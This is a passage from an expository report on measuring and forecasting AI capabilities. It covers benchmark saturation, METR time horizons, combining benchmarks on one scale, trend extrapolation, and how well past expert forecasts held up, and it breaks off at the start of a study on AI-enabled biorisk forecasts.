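**saturation index = e^(−R²), where R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE**

The index is 1 when the two scores are equal and falls towards 0 as the gap between them grows relative to the error. An index of 0.7 or more counts as high. The figure of 29 depends heavily on how the researchers calculated the error. To stop the largest benchmarks from dominating, they replaced the number of questions with its square root, so a test with 1,000 questions counts as if it had about 32.

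Suppose the best system scores 92% on that test and the fifth best scores 88%. The adjusted index is 0.75, which counts as high saturation. Counting all 1,000 questions gives an index of about 0.0001, which counts as very low. When Akhtar and colleagues changed the adjustment, fewer than a quarter of the benchmarks stayed in the same saturation category (out of five), but their ranking changed little. The study is therefore more reliable for ranking benchmarks by saturation than for counting how many are saturated.

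The index can also be high when every leading system does badly. Akhtar and colleagues call this stagnation and distinguish it from true saturation, where scores are close to the highest the test allows. But the index can't distinguish the two, because they take the best observed score as the ceiling. If the leading systems cluster at 30%, a better one could still score higher.

Older benchmarks and those with fewer questions tended to be more saturated. The link with size is partly built into the index, because a larger test has a smaller standard error. Keeping the questions private made no clear difference, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, too few to rule out a benefit.

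### Harder tests

Adding tasks near an AI's level reduces uncertainty about its ability much more than adding the same number of easy ones. In the earlier example, the ability estimate for an AI four units above 40 equally difficult tasks had a standard error of 1.19. Adding ten tasks at the AI's own level would reduce this to 0.56. The same reduction would take about 140 additional tasks like the original 40.

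Such tasks are expensive because people have to build them, check them and often complete them. METR had timed humans on only five of the 31 long tasks in its January suite and estimated the length of the rest. In a progress report for February, METR (2026) already described the new suite as "nearly saturated".

David Slater, a co-founder of the security company Armadin, told Axios that the company's AI agents had surpassed every public cyber benchmark within four weeks, with extra training and human expertise. In Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests*, he calls for tests that resemble real systems and also measure the effort or cost of an attack. Measuring cost would help even on a saturated test, because the cost of solving a task can keep falling after the success rate reaches 100%. Cost also affects the expected loss from attacks, since attackers can make more attempts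 when each one is cheaper.

In November 2026, METR published results from a suite of much longer tasks (Kinniment, Shetty et al., *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). Faisal (2026), citing The Information, reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a human about a working week. At 40 hours, that is well beyond the old suite's 16-hour limit, so the longer tasks have extended the measurable range. METR nevertheless says in the report's full title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

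METR also added tasks that require judgement. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. A test that every system fails has the reverse of the ceiling problem, because it gives an upper limit on ability but no lower one. It also cannot show whether one system came much closer to passing than another. Finer grades of partial success could show this, but they would depend on the graders' judgement.

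### Joining benchmarks on one scale

Researchers can also combine tests of different difficulty, so that the harder ones still distinguish between systems when the easier ones saturate. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines 1,324 scores from 179 AI systems on 38 benchmarks. It applies the item response formula to a system's overall score on a benchmark instead of its chance of solving one task. This gives estimates of each system's ability and each benchmark's difficulty and slope.

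Two systems can be compared without taking the same tests if other systems' scores link those tests. Suppose one system scores 88% on an easy benchmark and 12% on a hard one, and both benchmarks have a slope of 1. The system's ability is two units above the easy benchmark's difficulty and two units below the hard one's, so the hard benchmark is four units more difficult. If a newer system takes only the hard benchmark and scores 50%, its ability is four units above the easy benchmark's difficulty.

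The method underlies the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research organisation Epoch AI updates as new scores appear. The unit is arbitrary, so Ho and colleagues also converted abilities into METR's time horizons:

**50% time horizon in minutes = e^(3.69 × ability − 4.58)**

Ability explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizons. But a small difference in ability corresponds to a large difference in time horizon. The ability scores of the ten best systems in the study were within about 0.2 units of one another, and a difference of that size corresponds to a doubling of the time horizon.

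Even after the tests are joined, evidence remains scarce at the top of the scale. Few systems do well on the newest benchmarks, so most scores lie near zero, where the curve is almost flat. Ho and colleagues think the method probably overestimates these benchmarks' difficulty. If so, it may also overestimate the ability of a system that does well on them, until more scores correct the scale.

Using a single scale also assumes that one number can describe an AI. In the study, Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse than predicted on one that involves images. A general index can therefore rise because systems have improved at tasks that have little to do with a particular risk.

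Epoch AI reduced this problem with a version of the index that combines about 15 cyber benchmarks. In June 2026, it estimated that Claude Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval: 3 to 13 months) and that GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). Many of the older benchmarks were too close to saturation to separate the two models, so combining only their scores would have added little information about the difference. The gap appeared on newer, harder benchmarks such as ExploitBench and ExploitGym.

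A benchmark's highest achievable score can be uncertain. ExploitGym asks an AI to turn software flaws into working attacks, but its creators think only 60–70% of the flaws allow the required kind of attack. Epoch AI therefore treated 65% as the maximum score. With a slope of 1, a score of 60% would put an AI 0.4 units above the benchmark's difficulty if the maximum were 100%, but 2.5 units above it if the maximum were 65%. Epoch AI found that its results barely changed with any maximum of 50% or more, but the choice of maximum would matter more as scores approached it.

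No unsaturated benchmark measured how well AI finds flaws in source code, an important skill, so Epoch AI looked at the flaws that 21 large organisations reported. The number of serious flaws was 142% above the 2025 average in April 2026 and 262% above it in May, after some companies received early access to Mythos Preview. But Anthropic had also offered up to $100 million in credits for using its models, and older systems might have found many of the same flaws with that much funding. The increase therefore doesn't measure how much better the new AI was at finding flaws.

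A review of Anthropic's internal data shows that a broader judgement can carry a wider range of uncertainty than the statistical interval from an index. METR estimated from the company's benchmark index that progress since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). For progress on well-defined tasks overall, METR thought the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3. It warned that the index measured tasks whose results are easy to check, and might exaggerate the real improvement.

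Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, similarly objects to time horizons calculated from Epoch's index. He cites data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally to argue that these figures greatly overstate the length of real research tasks that AI can complete. Adding more benchmarks of the same kind would not resolve his objection, because they could all favour tidy tasks with checkable answers.

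### Reading how an AI solved a task

A benchmark usually records only whether an AI solved each task, and discards the transcript of its attempt. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (October 2026), a study by researchers at LASR Labs, AISI and other institutions, tests whether such transcripts can still be used to distinguish between systems with perfect scores.

The researchers simulated saturation with tasks and AI systems from the past:

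1. They treated a task as saturated if the three best systems from the previous half-year had all solved it.
2. For each newer system, they kept only transcripts of saturated tasks that it had solved correctly.
3. They estimated its ability from those transcripts, using earlier systems of known ability for comparison.
4. They checked the estimate against the system's ability on harder tasks, which they had held back.

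The best method used an AI judge to compare transcripts from two systems at a time. Across 16 systems, its mean squared error was 0.26, compared with 1.37 for an estimate without transcripts, which is the 5.3-fold reduction the study reports. In the original units, the typical error fell by a factor of 2.3, from about 1.17 to 0.51.

The comparison also used a weak baseline. The estimate without transcripts assigned each new system the average ability of systems from the previous half-year, although new systems are usually better. A forecaster would at least continue the recent trend, so using transcripts may improve less on ordinary practice than on this baseline.

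The method worked best in coding and cybersecurity. In science and maths, its advantage was not statistically significant. The squared error on cyber tasks rose almost fourfold when the researchers hid the AI's reasoning, and by a similar amount when they hid its use of tools. This could be a problem with commercial systems, whose developers often withhold the reasoning. Even so, the method beat the simple average for all six commercial systems that the researchers tested on coding without seeing the reasoning.

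The judge failed badly when AI systems began to work in a new way. In early 2025, the first widely used reasoning models wrote out long chains of intermediate steps before answering. When the judge compared these models with older systems, it rated their mathematical ability 2.1 to 3.0 units too low. With a slope of 1, an error of that size would turn a real 50% chance of solving a task into a predicted chance of 5–11%. Removing the reasoning from the transcripts only about halved the squared error.

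The researchers discovered this failure because they had kept harder tasks on which to check the judge. A forecaster who uses transcripts because no harder tasks exist cannot make this check. Transcripts can still help fill the gap between one test and the next, but an estimate based on them needs a wider range when a system's training or workings differ from those of the systems used for comparison.

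## How far can a trend be carried beyond the last observation?

Forecasters estimate the abilities of future AI systems by extending a trend in earlier systems' results. The choice of trend makes little difference to forecasts of METR's time horizons a few months ahead. About a year ahead, it matters more than the error in measuring any one system, and two years ahead, it can change the forecast by a factor of more than 20. The standard statistical interval leaves out this uncertainty because it is calculated as if the past trend will continue.

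### The prediction interval for a straight line

METR plots the logarithm of each leading system's time horizon against its release date and fits a straight line. On this scale, a straight line means exponential growth, in which the horizon doubles at regular intervals. For a line with height *a* and slope *b*, the prediction interval for a system released on date *x*₀ is:

**a + b·x₀ ± t × s × √(1 + 1/n + (x₀ − x̄)² / Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²)**

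Here *n* is the number of systems in the data, *s* is the typical distance of their results from the line, and *x̄* is their average release date. The multiplier *t* depends on *n* and the chosen level of confidence. Under the square root, the 1 represents the scatter of individual systems and 1/*n* represents uncertainty about the line's height. The last term represents uncertainty about the line's slope, and equals the squared distance between the forecast date and the average date, divided by the spread of the dates in the data. A small error in the slope has little effect near the average date, but the effect grows with distance from it.

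In an invented example, 11 systems came out at regular intervals over two years, and a typical result differed from the trend line by a factor of 1.4 (*s* = 0.15 on a log10 scale).

| Date of the forecast | Top ÷ bottom of the 90% interval |
|---|---|
| Middle of the data | 3.8 |
| Last observation | 4.3 |
| One year later | 6.0 |
| Two years later | 9.4 |
| Five years later | 47 |

A longer record narrows the interval. If the same 11 systems had come out over six years, the ratio two years ahead would be 5.3 instead of 9.4. But the older results help only if the trend was the same throughout.

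### Three curves through the same past

The formula does not account for the possibility that the line bends. The next table shows three invented histories that all reach a 12-hour horizon today, where *t* is now time in years.

| Curve (hours) | Two years ago | One year ago | In one year | In two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S-curve: 120 / (1 + 9e^(−2.08t)) | 12 minutes | 99 minutes | 56 hours | 105 hours |
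| Exponential: 12 × 2^(3t) | 11 minutes | 90 minutes | 96 hours | 768 hours |
| Accelerating: 12 × 2^(3.3t + 0.2t²) | 13 minutes | 84 minutes | 136 hours | 2,027 hours |

The curves are within 20% of one another at both past dates. METR's interval for a single system often spans a factor of four, so measurements like METR's are too imprecise to distinguish between the curves at those dates. But two years ahead, the highest forecast is 19 times the lowest.

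Real data have the same problem. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a post on the forum LessWrong, fitted four curves to METR's results up to December 2025. One was exponential, two accelerated and one levelled off. All four fitted about equally well, but the curve that levelled off almost never reached a horizon of one month, while the other three eventually did. A METR researcher replied that results going back to 2019 would probably count against some of the curves. When those results were added, the four still scored about the same.

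Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) argue in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that METR's data support an S-curve at least as well as an exponential. They fitted an S-curve to 15 leading systems and found that its inflection point, where the curve is at half its maximum and growth begins to slow, was 6 June 2025. METR estimated horizons of 94 minutes for a system released that April and 109 minutes for one released in July, which implies a maximum of a little over three hours. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, whose horizon METR put at 12 hours, in the same week as the preprint.

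That curve was wrong, but an S-curve with a higher maximum could fit the longer record. Ge and colleagues also prove that if several S-curves start one after another and multiply together, their product can look exponential until the last one levels off. They suggest that early growth came from larger models and recent growth from training models to reason step by step. If so, exponential growth will last only as long as developers keep finding new methods, and past time horizons can't show whether they will.

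### One table, three doubling times

Even a forecaster who is sure that growth is exponential has to choose which part of the past to extend. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives three doubling times, depending on where the data start. The forecasts below extend each one from 12 hours:

**horizon after d days = 12 hours × 2^(d ÷ doubling time)**

| Data used | Doubling time | Growth in two years | Horizon after two years |
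|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 13-fold | 159 hours (about one working month) |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 48-fold | 571 hours (about three and a half working months) |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 295-fold | 3,530 hours (nearly two working years) |

The highest forecast is about 22 times the lowest. An error in the 12-hour starting point would change all three forecasts by the same factor, so it cannot explain the difference.

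METR gives no interval for the 89-day doubling time. Its interval for the 131-day doubling time is 107 to 161 days, which implies between 23-fold and 113-fold growth over two years. That range excludes both 13-fold and 295-fold growth.

The fastest and slowest forecasts differ by a factor of 1.5 after three months, 2.2 after six months and 4.7 after a year. After about eleven months, this gap is wider than METR's interval for a single recent system, whose ends differ by a factor of about four. Until then, better measurement of today's systems would help a forecaster most, but after that, uncertainty about which trend applies is larger.

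Forecasts of when AI will reach a given capability level look closer together than forecasts of the level it will reach by a given date. The horizon reaches 160 hours after 11 months on the fastest trend and after two years on the slowest. Two forecasters can therefore be only 13 months apart on when AI will manage month-long tasks, yet disagree 22-fold about the length of task it will manage two years from now. The 22-fold disagreement is what matters for a risk forecast about a particular year, because that forecast depends on what AI can do by then.

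The doubling times differ because progress seems to have sped up in 2024. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports a 90% acceleration in the Epoch Capabilities Index in April 2024 and a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizons that October. Both roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models. The faster pace since 2024 may be temporary, so it isn't clear whether to extend that pace or the slower average since 2019.

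Part of the apparent speed may also come from how METR measures it. When METR replaced its task suite in January 2026, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. The new tasks lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, although the systems had not changed. Over two years, the old doubling time gives 21-fold growth and the new one 48-fold.

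Equal multiples of the time horizon may not be equal amounts of progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) re-analysed METR's results to see how a task's difficulty for AI depends on how long it takes humans. They found that difficulty hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. GPT-4o, released in May 2024, had a horizon of about 5 minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had one of about an hour. The trend since 2024 may be steep partly because models were moving through this range. Nobody knows whether difficulty also rises unevenly among tasks longer than those METR has tested.

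### A doubling time that kept shrinking

AISI tracks a similar trend in 80% time horizons on its narrow cyber tasks. In November 2025, it estimated that these horizons were doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, its estimate had fallen to 4.7 months. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than either trend predicted. Over two years, the horizons would grow eightfold at the first rate and 34-fold at the second.

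AISI had tested whether the trend before Mythos Preview depended on any single system by refitting it with each one left out in turn. The doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months, so the fit looked stable. But this test can only show how consistent the systems already in the data are, and could not have predicted that the next two would break the trend.

AISI cautions that its curve "is not a future prediction, nor a fixed law", and could not tell whether the two systems marked an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend. AISI found a similar doubling time of 4.2 months in METR's software results since late 2024. This agreement makes rapid recent progress more credible, but it is weaker evidence about the future because both organisations test systems from the same few developers, and a slowdown at those developers would affect both trends.

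### What could bend the curve before 2030?

Since several curves fit the past, forecasters also have to consider what drives progress. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio et al.) presents four scenarios for 2030, developed with the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), each with a historical comparison.

| Scenario | AI systems in 2030 | Historical comparison |
|---|---|---|
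| Progress stalls | Quickly do tasks that take people hours, but unreliably and with a lot of human support | Passenger aircraft speeds, which levelled off around 1960 |
| Progress slows | Work as useful assistants, but are poor at learning new skills | Antibiotics, where discoveries slowed after the 1960s |
| Progress continues | Complete many month-long professional tasks on a computer, with people setting the overall direction | Moore's law, under which computing power on chips doubled about every two years for five decades |
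| Progress accelerates | Match or surpass people at cognitive tasks | DNA sequencing, which improved faster than exponentially from 2000 to 2020 |

Bengio and colleagues consider all four scenarios plausible and find little agreement among experts about which is most likely. They give no probabilities, so a forecaster would have to supply them to calculate an expected loss. The lowest scenario may already be too low for software, where GPT-6 Astra can reportedly complete tasks that take a person a working week. But the scenarios also cover reliability, physical tasks and dealing with people, which a software time horizon does not measure.

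The main argument for acceleration is that AI can help to develop better AI, which then helps even more. In a pilot survey that Bengio and colleagues cite, AI forecasting experts gave a 20% chance of six years of progress happening in two years, and skilled general forecasters gave 8%. The general forecasters' estimate rose to 18% when they assumed that AI outperformed human researchers on month-long projects.

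How much faster research would go depends on the work that AI does not speed up. If AI did 80% of the work ten times as fast and the other 20% took as long as before, research would take 28% of the original time, making it about 3.6 times as fast. Large experiments may be part of the slow 20%, because they can take a long time to show whether a new method works. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, RAND's review of forecasting methods (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), adds that automation might only maintain the current pace if further advances are becoming harder to find. A rising share of research done by AI is therefore not enough to show that progress will accelerate.

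The arguments for a slowdown are mostly about money, computing power and data. According to Bengio and colleagues, the computing power used to train the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, and there are probably enough chips and energy for this to continue until 2030. Paying for it may be harder, since the largest training runs cost about $500 million when they wrote, and they expected the next generation to cost between $1 billion and $10 billion. If the returns disappoint investors, spending could fall well before engineers reach a physical limit.

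*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) estimates the effect with a simple rule:

**future horizon growth = past horizon growth ÷ past compute growth × future compute growth**

If computing power grows at half its former rate, the time horizon takes twice as long to double. Suppose a 12-hour horizon is doubling every four months, and the growth rate of computing power halves after one year. The horizon reaches 160 hours after 18 months instead of 15, and 2,000 hours after 47 months instead of 30. The delay is longer for the more distant milestone because more of the growth towards it happens at the slower rate. This rule assumes that horizons and computing power keep the same relationship, which a new training method could change.

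Progress could also slow even if total computing power keeps growing as fast as before. Another LessWrong post, *METR time horizons now 10x/year*, predicts that time horizons will grow more slowly in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards, takes up a sizable share of spending on computing power. A developer can raise reinforcement learning's share of the budget from 1% to 50%, a fiftyfold increase, without spending more overall. After that, the share can at most double, and further growth has to come from a larger budget.

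More efficient training methods could offset a slowdown, but how fast they improve is uncertain. Bengio and colleagues report that studies cannot rule out any rate of improvement from twofold to sixfold a year. Over four years, that range compounds to between 16-fold and about 1,300-fold.

### How much independent evidence is there?

Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, set out to forecast capability milestones but found that the public data could not support the analysis without strong assumptions. He instead published an audit of the evidence up to 12 August 2026, covering 62 selected AI systems, and described three bottlenecks.

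To predict time horizons from computing power, researchers need systems for which they know both, and Costa found only seven. All 35 systems in the sample whose weights anyone can download had an estimate of computing power, but none had a METR horizon. Most of the closed systems had a METR horizon, but 19 of the 27 had no public estimate of computing power. These gaps are not random, because they depend largely on what companies choose to disclose.

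Changes to a benchmark also make a trend harder to extend. Costa compared seven systems' time horizons on METR's old and new task suites and found a slope of 1.21 on a logarithmic scale (95% confidence interval 1.02 to 1.39), so a doubling on the old suite corresponded to growth by a factor of about 2.3 on the new one. If the slope is really above 1, a forecaster who joins old and new results with a single conversion factor will get the wrong trend. But seven systems are too few to estimate the slope well, and Costa calculates that detecting a 10% departure from 1 would take about 31.

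His third bottleneck is that most of the evidence has one source. Of the 71 quantitative results in the audit, 52 (73%) came from METR's time-horizon programme. That probably overstates METR's share of the field's evidence, because Costa chose many of the systems for an analysis that needed METR's data. The 52 results also appear to be the 50% and 80% horizons of the same 26 systems, and counting each system once would reduce METR's share to 58%. Still, an error in METR's tasks or scoring would affect all of its results, and collecting more METR results would not average it out.

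Other forecasting methods do not fully solve this problem. Sarma and colleagues reviewed expert surveys, prediction markets, models based on computing power, and trend extrapolation. (Language models drafted most of the review, and researchers directed, checked and revised it.) They found that forecasts of human-level AI had moved earlier across several methods, and took this consistency as a sign that the shift was meaningful. But survey respondents and prediction market traders can see METR's chart too, so the methods may agree partly because they share the same evidence.

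Sarma and colleagues also note that independent researchers have not systematically tried to reproduce the influential models based on computing power. Forecasts can also affect what they predict. Moore's law began as an observation about chips, and the industry then used it as a plan. A forecast of rapid AI progress may likewise come true because it attracts investment, or turn out wrong because governments or companies respond to it by slowing down.

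### The case for extrapolation

Despite these problems, some trends in computing have lasted much longer than theory gave reason to expect. Bengio and colleagues report that the relationship between training resources and performance has held over six orders of magnitude of model size. Anyone who kept expecting it to fail at the next tenfold increase would have been wrong several times. Ge and colleagues report that METR's exponential explained 98% of the variation in the logarithm of leading systems' horizons. A close fit does not show that growth will continue, but it does show that progress was fairly steady.

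Forecasters who refuse to extrapolate still have to assume some future level of AI capability. If they assume today's level, they are predicting no growth, while even the slowest of METR's three trends gives 13-fold growth in two years. Extending a trend at least produces a forecast that later results can contradict. The most reasonable way to extrapolate is to extend several trends from different starting dates, include at least one curve that levels off and one that accelerates, and treat the differences between them as part of the uncertainty.

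A past trend is a better guide when it tracks the quantity the forecaster needs. The relationships that held over six orders of magnitude predict technical measures, such as a model's error on text, but not what people can do with the model or what they will pay for it. For example, OpenAI discontinued GPT-4.5 even though its technical gains matched expectations.

### From capability to harm

The formula for expected loss does not include a time horizon, so a forecaster has to convert growth in the horizon into growth in losses, and no data show how. One invented conversion makes the yearly loss proportional to a power of the horizon:

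**growth in loss = (growth in horizon)^k**

If *k* is 1, losses grow as fast as the horizon. If *k* is 0.25, they only double when the horizon grows 16-fold. For *k* between these values, losses would grow 1.9-fold to 13-fold in two years on METR's slowest trend, and 4.1-fold to 295-fold on its fastest. The highest of these figures is about 155 times the lowest, compared with 22 times for capability alone.

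The real relationship is unlikely to be so smooth, because losses can jump when AI removes a bottleneck and level off when defenders respond. Bengio and colleagues warn that even if benchmark results were easy to predict, the real-world effects would remain highly uncertain.

Sarma and colleagues distinguish between the dates when a capability first exists, when people use it widely, and when it measurably changes society. American factories took decades to become more productive after adopting electricity, but ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months. Crime does not closely match either case, because criminals do not need a regulator's approval or a company-wide reorganisation, but they do need access to the AI, and a developer may restrict its strongest system. Serious harm could begin with a few capable users long before the technology is common, so a forecast of average adoption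 would give the wrong date for when that harm starts.

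## Have earlier forecasts allowed for enough uncertainty?

Researchers can now check some AI forecasts against results. In a survey of forecasts for 2025, people's ranges for benchmark scores contained the result about as often as they should have, but their ranges for AI's wider effects missed too often. Specialists have also predicted that some capabilities would arrive years later than they did. Forecasts of harm are much harder to check, and nobody can yet fairly compare real losses with SaferAI's estimates for the saturated level.

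### Scoring a range

A forecaster who always gives enormous ranges will rarely be wrong, but the ranges will be useless. Counting how often ranges contain the truth does not penalise this. The interval score does, because it adds the width of the range to a penalty for missing:

**score = width + (2 ÷ α) × distance from the range to the outcome**

The distance is zero if the outcome falls inside the range, and α is the probability the forecaster assigns to the outcome falling outside it. For a 90% range, α is 0.1, so each unit of distance adds 20 points to the score, and lower scores are better.

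Suppose two forecasters give 90% ranges for the same loss, one from $1 million to $10 million and the other from $0.3 million to $30 million. On a log10 scale, where equal ratios count as equal distances, the ranges are 1 and 2 units wide.

| 90% range | Score if the loss is $5 million | Score if the loss is $20 million |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million to $10 million | 1.0 | 7.0 |
| $0.3 million to $30 million | 2.0 | 2.0 |

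If the loss is $5 million, both ranges contain it, so the narrow one scores better. A loss of $20 million is 0.30 units above the top of the narrow range, which adds a penalty of 6.0 points, so the wide one scores better. If every loss were one of these two amounts, the narrow range would have the better average score as long as fewer than about one in six were $20 million. The narrow range can also score better after a small miss, as it does at $11 million, where its score is 1.8.

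With a multiplier of 20, forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the 5th and 95th percentiles they actually believe in. Raising the top of a range by a small amount *d* always adds *d* to the score, but reduces the penalty by 20*d* when the outcome is higher still. The change is therefore worthwhile only if the chance of a higher outcome is more than one in twenty. The same reasoning applies to lowering the bottom of the range.

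### Benchmark scores and wider effects in 2025

According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, 421 people answered an AI Digest survey about where AI would stand at the end of 2025. Most had some experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, so they were more inclined than most people to predict fast progress. Participants could add an 80% range to each forecast.

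| Quantity at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result | 80% ranges that contained the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research, human experts = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software faults) | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (operating a computer) | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
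| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
| Americans who name technology as the country's main problem | 2% | 0.6% | 73% |

The ranges were meant to contain the result 80% of the time. Across the five benchmarks, 81% of them did, but for the last two rows only 65% did. If errors followed a bell curve, the ranges in those two rows would have had to be about 1.4 times as wide to reach 80%.

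These percentages are less reliable than they would be if the 906 ranges were independent, because the ranges covered only seven outcomes. Everyone who answered a question was forecasting the same outcome, so one surprising result could fall outside many ranges at once. Only about a third of those who answered gave a range, and they may have been the more careful ones. Epoch AI also raised the OSWorld result from 66.3% to 72.6% after publication, and the 86% may be based on the older figure.

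The table also shows errors in the median separately from errors in the ranges. On FrontierMath the median forecast was almost perfect, but slightly too few ranges contained the result, so many people's ranges were too narrow or in the wrong place. On SWE-bench Verified the median was seven points too high, but 87% of the ranges still included the result. A median can also be accurate because errors cancel out. FrontierMath forecasts made before OpenAI announced o3 had a median about 30% below the final result, and later ones had a median about 10% above it.

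The error on Cybench matters most here because SaferAI used that benchmark. Some forecasters had not extended the existing trend. Others thought developers would hesitate to publish high cybersecurity scores for fear of scrutiny. This second group may have misjudged what companies would publish rather than what AI could do, and a range for AI capability would not have covered that mistake.

Forecasters underestimated revenue by almost half. Many extrapolated growth of two to three times a year, but revenue grew about 4.8-fold. They also started from an outdated figure of $4.7 billion, when revenue at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Even tripling the correct figure would have given only $19 billion. The median forecast for public concern was about three times too high. Because these errors were in opposite directions, no single correction for optimism or pessimism would have fixed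 both, but wider ranges would have helped with each.

The survey also included yes-or-no questions about risk. OpenAI grades its models' dangerous capabilities from low to critical, and participants estimated the chance that each grade would rise during 2025. The median estimate was 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for the ability to act autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. All three grades rose. The Brier score, a common measure for such forecasts, is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The average score for the three medians is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time. Three questions are too few to judge the forecasters' skill, and the grades reflect OpenAI's judgement of its own models, not any harm.

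### Panels overtaken within weeks

The Forecasting Research Institute (2025) launched its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel with 339 specialists in computer science, industry, economics and policy. The institute surveys them about once a month, along with superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions.

In late 2025, a Forecasting Research Institute survey asked what the best AI score would be on LiveCodeBench Pro Hard, a set of difficult programming problems. According to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert forecast was 14% for 2026 and 33% for the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, matching the forecast for 2030.

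This result is less dramatic than it sounds, because the problem set is small and changes over time. A reader commenting under the institute's post pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. When the panel answered, the four best models had each solved one problem, and together they had solved three. The difference between 14% and 33% is about three problems. If the 15 were a random sample of such problems, the 95% confidence interval for GPT-5.2's true success rate would run from 12% to 62%, which only just includes 14%. Later versions of the set may also be harder. But the institute says that the forecast will resolve at 33% or more whatever happens next, so the median was too low for the question as asked.

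The same post shows wide disagreement, with a quarter of the superforecasters expecting at least 60% by 2030. A panel's median can be far too low even when many of its members are right. The post does not show whether individual ranges were too narrow.

In spring 2026, when METR's 80% time horizon stood at 1.5 hours, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts, superforecasters and the public what it would be at the end of the year. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives median forecasts of 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview.

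To reach 3.4 hours by December, the horizon would have had to double about every 216 days. That is slower than the slowest of METR's three trends for the 50% horizon, so the experts had in effect forecast a slowdown. The May result was still below their median, so it did not prove them wrong, but the horizon had already grown by nearly as much as they had expected by December, with more than seven months to go. Similarly, a month after making predictions for 2026, a forecaster who now works at METR wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that those about software engineering "already feel much too conservative".

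The spread of a panel's estimates can also make a forecast look more certain than the panel's members are. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half of the total variation in forecasts came from disagreement between experts and about half from each expert's own uncertainty. A chart of only the experts' central estimates therefore leaves out about half the variance. If disagreement alone gave a 90% range from 1 to 10, adding an equal variance on a log scale for individual uncertainty would increase the ratio between the ends of the range from 10 to about 26.

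### Forecasts that ran too fast

Other forecasters overestimated progress. In *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, the AI Futures Project, a group known for predicting rapid progress, reviews its members' answers to the 2025 survey. Compared with other participants, one member did worst on SWE-bench Verified and two did worst on RE-Bench. All three had predicted faster progress than occurred.

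The same group, the AI Futures Project, wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over the work of improving AI and its capabilities then grow rapidly. The scenario's technical supplement, *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), gave a substantial chance that AI would code better than the best people by 2027. In a discussion of the group's own grading of the scenario's predictions for 2025, one reader was puzzled that the forecast of how much AI would speed up this work had scored so badly when the length of coding tasks AI could complete had grown so much. A forecaster can be roughly right about what AI can do on tests and still overestimate how much it speeds up work.

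The group has moved its dates in both directions. In May 2025 Lifland lengthened his forecast. At the end of the year his co-author Daniel Kokotajlo put his median for a similar milestone, which the group calls an automated coder, in late 2029. An automated coder is an AI so useful that its developer would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using it for programming. Three months later, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved that median to mid-2028, partly because of METR's new task suite and three newly tested models. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) shortened the group's timelines slightly further. A shift of well over a year in one quarter suggests that the date depends heavily on the latest few measurements. It does not show that the original forecast was wrong, because that forecast spread its probability over many years, some of which are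 still to come.

### A biological threshold reached years early

The most detailed test of a conditional risk forecast so far comes from biology. In a study for the Forecasting Research Institute, *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled general forecasters to estimate the chance that people would cause, by accident or on purpose, an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. Participants also estimated how that chance would change if AI passed certain tests by early 2026.

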